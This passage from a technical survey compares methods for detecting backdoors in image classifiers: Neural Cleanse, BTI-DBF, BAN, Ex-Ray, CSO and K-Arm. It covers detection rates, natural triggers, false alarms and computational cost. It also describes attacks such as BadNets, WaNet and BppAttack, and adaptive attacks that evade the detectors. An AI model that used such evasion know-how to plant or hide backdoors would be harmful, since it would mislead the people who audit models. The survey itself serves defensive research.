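The first term favours a mask whose selected features give the correct label. The second favours leaving out features that give a wrong label, since these might belong to the backdoor.

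Xu and colleagues noticed that a mask of all 1s scores well on the objective without revealing a backdoor. The first term is then the model's normal loss on clean images, which is already low. No features remain for the second term, so the last layer receives only zeros and can do little better than guess. With ten classes, assigning them equal probability gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 10\approx2.30$, which the objective rewards. In one of their CIFAR-10 examples, the mask values added up to 8,189 out of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remaining features was 2.30.

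They fix this by adding a penalty, $\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$, which grows with each selected feature. For a BadNets model, the penalty reduced the sum of the mask from 8,054 to 2,259. They then ran the original and repaired versions on 20 models for each attack.

| Models | Flagged by BTI-DBF | Flagged by repaired BTI-DBF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clean | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BadNets | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
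| Blended | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Warping (WaNet) | 7 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Input-specific | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| BppAttack | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The original version missed most plain patches, the easiest case for Neural Cleanse, but found nearly all the input-specific triggers. In *REFINE* (2025), BTI-DBF recovered a BadNets trigger well, but the pattern it recovered for a blended attack differed greatly from the real one. The two studies agree on blended triggers but not on patches, so the results of the unpenalised search may depend on the model and settings.

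The penalty also needs careful tuning. In the CIFAR-10 example, the mask covered 96% of the features at $\lambda=0.7$ but only 7% at $\lambda=0.8$. Xu and colleagues chose 0.75 by watching the size of the mask, which a defender can do without knowing whether the model has a backdoor.

### BAN adds noise to the weights

Xu and colleagues' own detector, BAN, combines the penalised mask with a search for small changes to the model's weights that activate a backdoor. Other researchers had found that such changes can activate a backdoor even when no image carries the trigger. The search has three steps.

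1. It multiplies each weight $w$ by $1+\delta$ and adjusts the values of $\delta$ to make the model as wrong as possible on clean images. On CIFAR-10, no weight may change by more than 30%.
2. It finds the mask $m$ on the original model, using the penalty.
3. It gives clean images to the altered model, keeps only the features outside the mask, and counts the answers.

A clean model's errors should spread over many labels. In a backdoored model, the altered weights push images along the shortcut to the target label, so the errors concentrate there. In a test with a small, simple network, the backdoored model assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target label, compared with 419 for the clean model. Results from the noise alone varied from run to run, so BAN also needs the mask.

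BAN never produces a trigger image, so it is better described as related to trigger inversion than as an example of it. A defender learns that the model has a backdoor and which label the backdoor targets, but not what the trigger looks like.

### The methods side by side

Xu and colleagues tested six detectors on three network designs. Each row of the table below gives totals for 60 CIFAR-10 models, 20 of each design. The BTI-DBF results are for its repaired version.

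| Models (60 of each) | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF, repaired | BAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets, flagged | 56 | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended, flagged | 59 | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warping (WaNet), flagged | 34 | 27 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Input-specific, flagged | 0 | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack, flagged | 9 | 11 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
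| Clean, wrongly flagged | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

Neural Cleanse and TABOR missed every input-specific backdoor and most of the BppAttack ones, and TABOR's extra penalties gave it no advantage. But both methods found nearly all the blended triggers, which covered the whole image. A trigger's size is therefore a poor guide to whether a pixel search can find it. A fixed pattern gives the search something consistent to recover, and part of the pattern may be enough to activate the backdoor.

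The feature-space methods found many more of the input-specific and BppAttack backdoors than Neural Cleanse did, but they did worse on patches and raised false alarms. UNICORN flagged a third of the clean models as backdoored.

BAN had the best overall record, though its developers, Xu and colleagues, ran the comparison and set up all the competitors. FeatureRE's default settings did not work even on BadNets, so they loosened its constraints. UNICORN's defaults flagged every model, clean or not, so they adjusted those too. Different choices might have given either method better results. Having to adjust the settings is also a drawback, because a defender with one suspect model has no labelled examples to guide the adjustment.

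On larger datasets, Xu and colleagues tested only ten models per attack. BAN found all the warping and input-specific backdoors in models trained on two 200-class datasets and flagged no clean models. The repaired BTI-DBF found six of the ten warping backdoors on one dataset and nine of the ten on the other.

Xu and colleagues attribute the poor results on patches to BadNets leaving a weaker trace in feature space than newer attacks do. But Tajalli and colleagues measured ten attacks in 2026 and found that patch and blended triggers left large traces in both the features and the weights. Tajalli and colleagues compared clean images with triggered ones, whereas Xu and colleagues used only clean images, as a defender must. A trace that is obvious in the first comparison can still be hard to find without the trigger.

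Some backdoors that are hard to detect are easy to remove. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models of one design on clean images alone, without a recovered trigger. The attack success rate fell to 1.1% for warping, 0.5% for input-specific triggers and 4.5% for BppAttack, but stayed at 88% for BadNets and almost 100% for the blended attack. The pattern did not fully hold on a transformer, where the input-specific trigger still worked 55% of the time. Fine-tuning with BAN's weight noise cut the success rate of all five attacks on the first design to below 5%.

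### Weaker poisoning and newer attacks

The backdoors in these comparisons were strong. Xu and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training images for BadNets, far more than the attack needs. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* retested several methods in 2025 with the least poisoning that still gave a high attack success rate. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the poisoning rate was 0.1%. Each detector ran five times on each of ten models per attack, and a detection counted only if the method also identified the correct target label.

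| CIFAR-10 models | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets, detected | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| Warping (WaNet), detected | 26% | 56% | 34% |
| Input-specific, detected | 44% | 34% | 32% |
| BppAttack, detected | 0% | 40% | 6% |
| Clean, correctly passed | 72% | 52% | 0% |

UNICORN kept its advantage on warping and BppAttack, but at a much lower level, and it still flagged about half the clean models. BTI-DBF flagged all of them. The study added a threshold to BTI-DBF because the original method always names the most frequent label as the target and so cannot declare a model clean. A stricter threshold let 40% of the clean models pass but cut BadNets detection to 12%. Xu and colleagues reported no false alarms for the original BTI-DBF on the same dataset, so the two groups must have applied different decision rules.

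The study's own best detector, which suppresses each class's ordinary features, found 88% of the warping backdoors and 84% of the input-specific ones, but only 36% of the BppAttack ones.

Results also varied sharply by dataset. Neural Cleanse detected none of the BppAttack backdoors on CIFAR-10 but all of them on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues saw a similar difference, with none of 20 detected on one CIFAR-10 network design and 13 of 20 on traffic signs. A failure on one dataset therefore does not show that a method can never find that type of trigger.

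Nearly every detector did poorly in three cases in the 2025 tests. When a warping trigger worked on only one source class in CIFAR-10, no detector found more than 24% of the backdoors. For input-specific triggers on a 40-class set of small photographs, the best detector found 28%. The third case was an ordinary patch that worked on one source class. When the attacker also put the patch on correctly labelled images of other classes, as the TrojAI testers did, Neural Cleanse's detection rate for BadNets fell from 94% to 48%, and UNICORN's fell from 80% to 56%.

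Faint patterns that cover the whole image remain a problem for BTI-DBF in particular. *Checkerboard* (2026) found that BTI-DBF could not recover such a trigger, and that the images it generated did not lead the model to any consistent label. BTI-DBF has to assign each feature to either the ordinary content or the backdoor, which may be impossible when the trigger overlaps the content everywhere.

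Tajalli and colleagues' measurements give some reason to search for backdoors in more than one place. Of the ten attacks they measured, BppAttack changed the pixels least, an adaptive patch attack was hardest to distinguish in feature space, and Grond left the smallest trace in the weights. Attacks with smaller pixel changes tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights. However, most of these measurements require the attacker's trigger, so they show where evidence exists but not that a defender could recover it.

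## Why do clean models sometimes look backdoored?

The more kinds of trigger a search can represent, the more often it finds one that works in a clean model. UNICORN, for example, found more kinds of backdoor than Neural Cleanse but raised many more false alarms. Even Neural Cleanse's simpler search returns a working trigger for every label of every model, so the decision rule must separate planted triggers from patterns the model would respond to anyway.

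### Natural triggers

*EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean ImageNet classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when they had a 25×25-pixel patch in the corner. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. Patterns like this are called natural triggers. Some work on images of every class, and others only make the model mistake one class for a similar one.

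A clearer case is a clean traffic-sign model from the TrojAI programme, in which two classes of blue octagonal sign differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A search for a patch that would make the model classify one sign as the other produced something resembling the second sign's symbol. The patch was as small as many planted triggers, and both Neural Cleanse and ABS, the method that starts from suspicious neurons, reported a backdoor.

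Allowing larger triggers causes more false alarms. The planted polygons in that TrojAI round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels, so a detector needs a high size limit to find them all. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, ABS wrongly flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024), which presents a competing detector based on model weights, reports many false alarms from TABOR despite its extra penalties. It attributes the false alarms to small natural features that act like triggers.

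### How common are they?

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from public sources, 40 of them image classifiers. They found 315 natural triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22×22 pixels made one ImageNet classifier give 94% of the 50,000 validation images the same label. The patch is smaller than the 24×24 square that Wang and colleagues planted in their PubFig model to test Neural Cleanse.

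The number of natural triggers depends on what counts as one. Tao and colleagues accepted any trigger that was no larger than a planted trigger of the same type, and some of those types are very large. For 20 CIFAR-10 models, they report the highest success rate among five or six target labels:

| Type of natural trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| Half of another image | 99.95% |
| Patch | 88% |
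| Blended pattern | 86% |
| Colour filter | 68% |
| Warping | 32% |

The first result is unsurprising, since replacing half of a picture often changes what it shows. The patch result is more troubling for trigger inversion, because Neural Cleanse treats small patches as evidence of tampering. Natural warping triggers were much less effective, so a warp that works on nearly every image is stronger evidence of a planted backdoor.

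The training data seems to be the main cause. Tao and colleagues computed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different designs. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, which suggests that the models had learned the same shortcuts from the same images.

Neural Cleanse found only 24 of the natural triggers in the 56 models, while ABS found 53. A detector can therefore avoid some false alarms simply because its search is too weak to find the natural triggers.

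The TrojAI results show how often natural triggers affected the final verdict. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors misclassified. These made up 4% to 14% of the clean models in nine of the first twelve rounds. In the August 2020 round, the figure was only 2 of 72, although Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the clean training models from that round had natural triggers. Both figures can be right because a detector can find a natural trigger and still reject it as evidence, and because the count leaves out models that only a minority of teams misjudged.

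The programme tried to suppress natural triggers with adversarial training, which trains a model on images altered to fool it. ABS raised fewer false alarms in the next round. But in two later rounds, the clean models that most detectors got wrong had generally received stronger adversarial training than the others. Reese and colleagues did not establish whether the training caused the errors.

They also optimised patches against models from the last image-classification round. Some of these patches recovered planted triggers. The others worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models. They report that none of these others exceeded an 80% success rate when small and placed on a sign, whereas planted triggers worked almost every time. They conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the programme's scores. This conclusion applies only to the TrojAI models, since Tao and colleagues'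 ImageNet patch succeeded well over 80% of the time.

### Is a false alarm harmless?

In its original tests, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 24 clean labels, all but one of them in the YouTube Face model. Wang and colleagues argued that this was not a problem in practice, because the flagged labels are more vulnerable than the others, which makes the warning useful, and the defender can repair them with little loss of accuracy.

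The affected models did have backdoors, so the overall verdict was correct. The reply is less convincing for a defender who has to accept or reject a model. A small patch that fools a clean model is a real weakness that an attacker can exploit. But it is not evidence that the supplier tampered with the model, and a replacement trained on the same data may have the same weakness.

False alarms are a bigger problem when backdoors are rare. In the low-poisoning tests in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Neural Cleanse found 90% of the BadNets backdoors on CIFAR-10 and flagged clean models in 28% of runs. Suppose a defender checks 1,000 such models, of which 10 have backdoors. At these rates, Neural Cleanse would flag 9 backdoored models and about 277 clean ones, so only about 3% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

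Repairing the flagged models instead is reasonable, but natural triggers are harder to remove. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 models on the triggers they had recovered. In the backdoored models, the average size of the trigger needed to fool the model rose from 19 to 97, and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. In the clean models, the size rose only from 26 to 60, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Tao and colleagues had more success with one CIFAR-10 model, where retraining on natural patches reduced the success rate of newly found patches from 95% to 27% and lowered accuracy by 2 points.

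### Three decision rules and the same problem

Neural Cleanse compares each label's mask with the other labels' masks. This helps if every label has a natural trigger of roughly the same size, because none of them stands out, but it fails if one class has an especially strong visual feature, such as a distinctive symbol. Natural triggers can also hide a real backdoor by making the clean labels' masks smaller or more varied. Before repair, the average trigger size was 26 in Liu and colleagues' clean models and 19 in their backdoored ones, which is a small gap.

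GangSweep's persistence test excludes ordinary adversarial examples because they fail when copied to other images. A natural trigger works on many images, so it can pass the test. This may be why three clean labels passed in one of Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models.

GangSweep then has to rely on its shift measures, mainly how far the perturbation raises the model's highest logit. A weak natural trigger may not raise it much, but a strong one, such as a patch showing a bird's beak, might raise it a lot. Zhu and colleagues did not test this on clean models with known natural triggers.

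MESA flags a label if the triggers it recovers for that label have a success rate above a threshold. Qiao and colleagues let the defender choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. Almost any threshold would have worked in their experiments, but the 3×3 patches they searched are probably too small for most natural triggers on CIFAR-10. With larger patches, a threshold that worked for 3×3 patches might flag many clean labels.

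To choose a threshold, the defender has to know what success rate to expect from a clean label. Testing clean models for the same task would provide an estimate, but *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a defender who had such a model could simply use it. This objection is strongest when the clean model performs as well as the suspect one. Clean models for similar tasks could still help set a threshold, although natural triggers differ between datasets.

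### What can ten classes show?

If the mask sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution whose median and spread the defender knows exactly, each label has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. If the labels are also independent, a ten-label model has a 21% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 43-label model has a 63% chance. To keep this chance at 5%, the threshold would have to be about 2.6 standard deviations for ten labels, 3.0 for 43 and 3.9 for the 1,283 labels in YouTube Face. Neural Cleanse's backdoored YouTube Face model scored 3.9, so it would have been borderline.

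The defender has to estimate the spread from the same few masks. With ten labels, the median absolute deviation is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest distances from the median, so a change in one or two classes can noticeably alter every label's anomaly index. Ten values are also very little evidence of how often a clean label would have a mask as extreme as the smallest one. If all ten labels are clean and interchangeable, each has a one in ten chance of having the smallest mask. Any stronger claim requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

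The assumption of a normal distribution does not hold up well. It would put about 29 of YouTube Face's labels beyond the threshold, but the clean model had none. In the 2025 tests, Neural Cleanse flagged clean models in 28% of runs with the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 38% with 43 traffic signs and 90% with 40 classes from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs. The last two have almost the same number of classes, so the images or models must account for most of the difference. An index above 2 has no fixed error rate, and for a ten-class model it is more useful for choosing which labels to inspect than for rejecting the model outright.

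### Ex-Ray checks what the trigger changes

Ex-Ray works on the output of another detector. It assumes that a natural trigger fools the model by changing the features that normally distinguish the two classes, whereas a planted trigger uses different ones. Suppose a search has found a trigger that turns class $V$ into class $T$. Ex-Ray then takes the following steps:

1. It looks for the smallest set of internal neurons that separates clean images of $V$ from clean images of $T$. Swapping the activations of these neurons between the two images must also swap the model's answers.
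2. It repeats the search with clean images of $V$ and the same images carrying the trigger.
3. It compares the two sets. If they overlap enough, it treats the trigger as natural.
4. If they do not overlap enough, it tries each set on the other pair of images. If each swap changes the answers as intended on more than 80% of images, it still treats the trigger as natural.
5. If every recovered trigger turns out to be natural, it declares the model clean.

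Let $A$ be the part of the model that produces the activations and $B$ the part that turns them into a label. The mask $M$ in the first step has to satisfy

$$B\big((1-M)\odot A(x_V)+M\odot A(x_T)\big)=T,$$

$$B\big(M\odot A(x_V)+(1-M)\odot A(x_T)\big)=V.$$

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can also fool the model by hiding features of $V$. Copying features from $T$ alone would not reveal which features of $V$ mattered.

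With $M_1$ for the two clean classes and $M_2$ for the trigger, the test for overlap is

$$\frac{\sum\min(M_1,M_2)}{\min\left(\sum M_1,\sum M_2\right)}>\beta.$$

For example, let $M_1=(1,1,0,0.5,0)$. A natural trigger with $M_2=(1,0.8,0,0,0)$ has an overlap of $1.8/1.8=1$. A planted trigger with $M_2=(0,0.2,1,0,1)$ has an overlap of $0.2/2.2\approx0.09$.

Liu and colleagues added Ex-Ray to three trigger searches and tested them on 552 clean TrojAI models and 276 backdoored with polygon triggers.

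| Search | Backdoored models flagged, before → after | Clean models flagged, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural Cleanse | 180 → 127 | 332 → 73 | 48% → 73% |
| SRI's search | 164 → 112 | 272 → 97 | 54% → 68% |
| ABS | 254 → 198 | 218 → 19 | 71% → 88% |

Ex-Ray removed most false alarms but also discarded some real triggers. The accuracy figures overstate the net benefit because two thirds of the models were clean. Labelling every model clean would have been 67% accurate, well above Neural Cleanse alone (53%) and not far below Neural Cleanse with Ex-Ray. If clean and backdoored models counted equally, the accuracy of Neural Cleanse alone would rise to 66%.

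Ex-Ray, after tuning on the published models, also raised ABS's AUC on hidden test models, from 0.74 to 0.89 in the August 2020 round and from 0.55 to 0.90 in the February 2021 round. ABS alone did badly in the later round partly because the defender had only two to five clean images per class, and it is easy to find a patch that happens to work on so few images.

Ex-Ray makes mistakes when its assumption fails. In one backdoored model, the target class had a red border where the other class had a white one, and the attacker's trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified the trigger as natural. In a clean model, two signs were so alike that almost any small disturbance could change the model's classification from one to the other. The recovered patch did not resemble the difference between them, so Ex-Ray still flagged the model as backdoored.

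An attacker can exploit this weakness by training the model to process triggered images like ordinary images of the target class. Liu and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Ex-Ray still flagged the backdoored model, but the share of the 20 clean models it wrongly flagged rose to 20% at moderate attack strengths and 65% at the highest usable strength. At that highest strength, the backdoored model's accuracy on clean images was 82%, down from 89% at the weakest.

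### Suppressing the class's own features

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO), published in December 2025, suppresses ordinary class features during the trigger search. This should weaken the candidate triggers for clean labels much more than those for the infected label.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier that scores an input $y$ for class $k$ as $w_k\cdot y$. In some such classifiers, $w_k$ is a weighted sum of the class's training examples. If the search can use only inputs at right angles to all those examples, a clean class scores exactly zero. For the infected label, $w_t$ also includes triggered images of other classes. These usually add a new direction to $w_t$, so the infected label can still have a positive score.

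Deep networks do not separate features so neatly, so CSO uses a penalty. It first takes a few clean images of the suspected class $t$, ten in most of the tests, and learns a mask $v_t$ over the activations in the last convolutional layer. The features inside the mask should be enough for the model to recognise the class, and those outside should not. For a candidate input $z$, the penalty is

$$C_t(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\Big(0,\cos\big(A(z),\,v_t\odot A(x_i)\big)\Big),$$

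where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the clean images of class $t$. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. CSO adds $\lambda C_t$ to the loss of an existing detector. In Neural Cleanse, $z$ is a clean image with the candidate patch, and the search now minimises the cross-entropy, the mask size and this similarity together. The outlier test stays the same.

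The researchers also added CSO to MMBD, the detector that searches for a large gap between logits. The table compares both detectors with and without CSO in the low-poisoning tests. Each row covers ten models, with five runs per model.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | With CSO | MMBD | With CSO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, clean, passed | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| GTSRB, clean, passed | 62% | 74% | 76% | 86% |
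| TinyImageNet, clean, passed | 10% | 28% | 78% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets, detected | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, warping (WaNet), detected | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, input-specific, detected | 44% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, BppAttack, detected | 0% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

CSO mainly helped Neural Cleanse detect backdoors. It did not reduce false alarms on CIFAR-10, and on TinyImageNet Neural Cleanse still flagged clean models in 72% of runs. MMBD benefited more evenly, with fewer false alarms on all three datasets. Each row covers only ten models, and five runs on the same model are not independent tests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

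BppAttack remained hard to detect, perhaps because suppressing the target class's features also suppresses much of the trigger. In the last convolutional layer, images with a BppAttack trigger had an average similarity of 0.63 to the target class's features, compared with 0.73 between clean images of that class. For BadNets, the figures were 0.32 and 0.56. More poisoning made BppAttack easier to detect. At a poisoning rate of 10%, MMBD detected 66% of BppAttack backdoors without CSO and 88% with it.

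CSO does not need many images or perfect labels. MMBD with CSO correctly classified only 70% of the clean CIFAR-10 models as clean when it had one clean image per class, but 92% when it had five. Mislabelling 30% of the images reduced its detection rate for a BadNets backdoor with one source class from 96% to 90%.

An attacker can make detection even harder by putting the trigger on correctly labelled images of other classes. MMBD with CSO detected 70% of backdoors of the same kind when these images were as numerous as the mislabelled ones, and 46% when they were three times as numerous.

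The researchers also tried to defeat CSO by using pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog". MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors. The combination did worse against an attacker who controlled the whole training process and made the internal activations of triggered and clean images hard to tell apart. MMBD alone detected none of those backdoors, and adding CSO raised the detection rate to 40%.

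## How much computation does each method need?

Most of the computation in trigger inversion goes into running the suspect model. At each step, the detector passes a batch of images carrying the candidate trigger through the model, then works backwards through the layers to find how to adjust the trigger. A method that searches each of $N$ labels separately therefore takes $N$ times as long as a single search. If the backdoor may be source-specific, the detector has $N(N-1)$ ordered pairs of source and target labels to search, and the time grows roughly with the square of $N$.

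In 2019, Wang and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse on their YouTube Face model, which has 1,283 labels. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label and 5.2 hours in total. Searching all 1,644,806 ordered pairs of labels at the same rate would take about 278 days, though each search might be quicker because it uses images from only one class. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a divide-and-conquer search that could multiply the 5.2 hours by about $\log N$ instead of $N$, where $N$ is the number of labels. With logarithms to base 2, that would take a little over two days.

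The size of the model and its images matters as much as the number of labels. Wang and colleagues say that a full search of their most complex models, such as the face-recognition models with Trojan-attack backdoors, could take up to 17 days. Those models have 2,622 labels, about twice as many as YouTube Face, so 17 days is more than nine minutes per label. They also have 16 layers and take images with 19 times as many pixels as those in YouTube Face. The searches for different labels are independent, so a defender with ten graphics processors could finish in about a tenth of the time, though the total computation would be the same.

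### Stopping unpromising searches early

Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough version of the trigger in its first few iterations and spends the rest refining it. Their faster scheme starts a search for every label, ranks the labels by mask size after each iteration, and tracks the 100 with the smallest masks. It stops once more than 50 labels on this list carry over to the next iteration's list ten times in a row. It then completes the search for the top 100 labels and for another 100 chosen at random, because the smallest masks alone would give the outlier test a misleading estimate of the model's normal mask size.

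On YouTube Face, the first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44, which cut the total from 5.2 hours to 1.3. The anomaly index was almost unchanged, at 3.92 against 3.91 for the full search, and the number of clean labels wrongly flagged fell from 23 to 9. The first stage still has to start every search and took 11% of the full running time by itself, so the scheme could never be more than about nine times faster than the full search on this model.

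Early stopping can also discard the right label. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, tested a version of it on models from the first four TrojAI rounds. In one model with 14 labels, it kept the five labels with the smallest triggers after ten steps, and the target label was not among them. The shortened search averaged 58% accuracy over the four rounds. Early stopping accounts for little of this poor result, since the full Neural Cleanse search was only 57% accurate in the last three rounds, about two percentage points better than the shortened one.

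Defenders can also limit each search separately. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which uses Neural Cleanse to test a new attack on image encoders, allows at most 300 iterations per class and ends the search early if the model's average confidence in the target label reaches 99%. This caps the running time, but a search that stops at the confidence threshold may end before the mask has finished shrinking.

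### Why was GangSweep slower on one dataset and faster on another?

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues ran GangSweep and Neural Cleanse on the same laptop graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 2080. On CIFAR-10, GangSweep took 913 seconds on average to check a model, compared with 653 for Neural Cleanse. On the VGG-Face model, with its 2,622 labels, GangSweep was 8.3 times faster.

The reversal implies that GangSweep needed far fewer steps or used fewer images than Neural Cleanse on VGG-Face. Both methods run one search per label, so the number of labels cannot explain the reversal. For the same batch of images, a GangSweep step takes more computation, because it runs and adjusts a generator as well as running the suspect model. Zhu and colleagues say that fewer than 15 epochs were enough to train each generator, because the perturbations do not need fine detail, but they give no matching figure for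 Neural Cleanse.

They also do not say whether they let Neural Cleanse stop early, as Wang and colleagues did in their own VGG-Face tests. If the first stage again took 11% of the full time, and Neural Cleanse then completed 200 of the 2,622 searches, stopping early would make it about five times faster and reduce GangSweep's speed advantage from 8.3 times to less than two. This is a rough estimate, and GangSweep might benefit from a similar shortcut.

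### What MESA's procedure implies

In each run, MESA trains a trigger generator and a statistics network that estimates entropy. Together they have well under a million weights, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18 model that Qiao and colleagues attacked, so most of the computation goes into running the suspect model.

Each MESA run lasts 50 epochs. The method needs one run per class to find the target label, then three more for each label it flags, one per threshold. A ten-class model with one infected label therefore needs 13 runs, or 650 epochs. At 8,000 images per epoch, 5.2 million images pass through the suspect model. The first stage already uses one of the three thresholds, so reusing the generator from that stage would save a run. If all ten labels were infected, the total would rise to 40 runs.

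By the same calculation, ten GangSweep generators trained for 15 epochs on 10,000 images would need 1.5 million passes. The simple pixel search that Qiao and colleagues used as a baseline ran for 5 epochs per trigger, so searching all ten labels would take 400,000 passes. These counts exclude the computation used by the generators, which is greater for GangSweep's ResNet than for MESA's small network.

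Sun and colleagues timed all three methods in 2025 on an Nvidia RTX 3060, using the BaEraser version of MESA. They report seconds per sample, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating how long a full scan would take.

| Dataset | Labels | GangSweep | Neural Cleanse | MESA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 10 | 1.36 | 2.32 | 15.91 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 12.04 | 74.84 | 430.24 |
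| PubFig | 83 | 57.33 | 249.69 | 3,320.87 |

MESA took between 12 and 58 times as long as GangSweep, a much larger gap than expected from the number of passes. The BaEraser version may use different settings from the original. GangSweep was also faster than Neural Cleanse on all three datasets, including the ten-class one, although Zhu and colleagues found it slower on ten-class CIFAR-10. Which of the two is faster on a small model probably depends on the implementation.

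### K-Arm treats labels as competing options

Shen and colleagues based K-Arm on the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide the plays between trying new machines and returning to the best so far. Each label and each ordered pair of labels is an "arm", which makes $N+N(N-1)=N^2$ arms.

K-Arm first works on every arm for two rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still succeeds on more than 99% of the images, or gives up after ten epochs. K-Arm then continues with one arm at a time. It picks an arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest score:

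$$A=\frac{s_{\text{first}}-s_{\text{now}}}{\text{time spent}}+\frac{10^5}{s_{\text{now}}},$$

where $s_{\text{first}}$ is the size of the arm's first working trigger and $s_{\text{now}}$ is its current size. (The paper prints the first numerator with the opposite sign, but its explanation makes clear that faster shrinking should raise the score.) Suppose one label's trigger has shrunk from 2,000 to 1,000 in ten seconds, and another's from 850 to 800. Their scores are 200 and 130, so K-Arm continues with the first label even though its trigger is still larger. It stops when it finds a trigger below a fixed size or runs out of time.

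The initial two rounds take a lot of computation when there are many arms, so K-Arm can screen the arms beforehand. Poisoned training images look like ordinary images of other classes but carry the target label, so a backdoored model tends to give that label a fairly high logit even on clean images. K-Arm keeps a label only if its logit ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images. This screening requires no gradient descent, and for ImageNet models it cut 1,000 labels to 20.

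Shen and colleagues timed each version on one Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000. The first two columns of results show averages over three TrojAI rounds, and the last two cover seven backdoored and seven clean ImageNet models, each with 1,000 labels.

| Method | TrojAI, seconds per model | TrojAI accuracy | ImageNet, seconds per model | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neural Cleanse | 32,000 | 57% | 221,000 | 71% |
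| ABS | 1,162 | 71% | 4,900 | 100% |
| K-Arm, no screening | 1,773 | 79% | 19,000 | 88% |
| K-Arm with screening | 138 | 78% | 224 | 100% |
| K-Arm with screening and reverse check | 278 | 89% | – | – |

Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with ABS and Neural Cleanse. Much of this saving seems to come from the screening, because the table shows that K-Arm without it was far faster than Neural Cleanse but slower than ABS.

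The reverse check in the last row doubles the time but removes many false alarms. When K-Arm finds a small trigger that turns class A into class B, it also searches for one that turns B into A. Two similar classes usually have small natural triggers in both directions, whereas a planted backdoor should produce a small trigger in only one.

Neural Cleanse was the slowest and least accurate method. Shen and colleagues explain that an exhaustive search also keeps shrinking the triggers for clean labels, and so finds more natural features that look like backdoors. Using more computation on every label can therefore make detection less accurate.

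For source-specific backdoors on ImageNet, "Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization" reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish and gives its time as two weeks. If each source-target pair took the 221 seconds that the table gives per label, all 999,000 pairs would take about seven years. K-Arm with screening took about 2,000 seconds, or 4,000 with the reverse check.

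An attacker can interfere with the screening by training the model to keep the target label's logit low on clean images. Shen and colleagues tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. As they strengthened the attack, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%. The models' own accuracy also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%, which a buyer might notice.

### Methods that do not search label by label

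BTI-DBF avoids the loop over labels because it searches for backdoor features without first choosing a target. BAN does the same and saves further time by not training a trigger generator. Xu and colleagues measured BAN at 56 seconds on a CIFAR-10 model, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE, which still searches each label. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, BAN was about five times as fast as BTI-DBF, taking 1,133 seconds compared with 5,793.

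Even without the loop, running time depends on the dataset. BAN took 20 times as long on the ImageNet subset as on CIFAR-10, and BTI-DBF took 75 times as long, probably because the subset's images are larger and each step needs more computation.

Sun and colleagues remove the loop over labels in another way, by running one search per image. For each image, their detector trains a generator to push the image towards its correct label, then reverses the resulting change to push it away. They check which wrong label the model returns and how readily it switches. The time rose only from 0.14 seconds on MNIST to 0.53 seconds on PubFig. Recovering an accurate trigger needs a second stage, which took 541 seconds per sample on PubFig, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse, so they run it only on the classes that the first stage flags.

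### Object detection and the ten-minute limit

Methods had to be fast enough to meet the time limits in TrojAI. The early image rounds allowed an average of 10 to 14 minutes per model, and Neural Cleanse ran out of time in all four rounds that Shen and colleagues entered.

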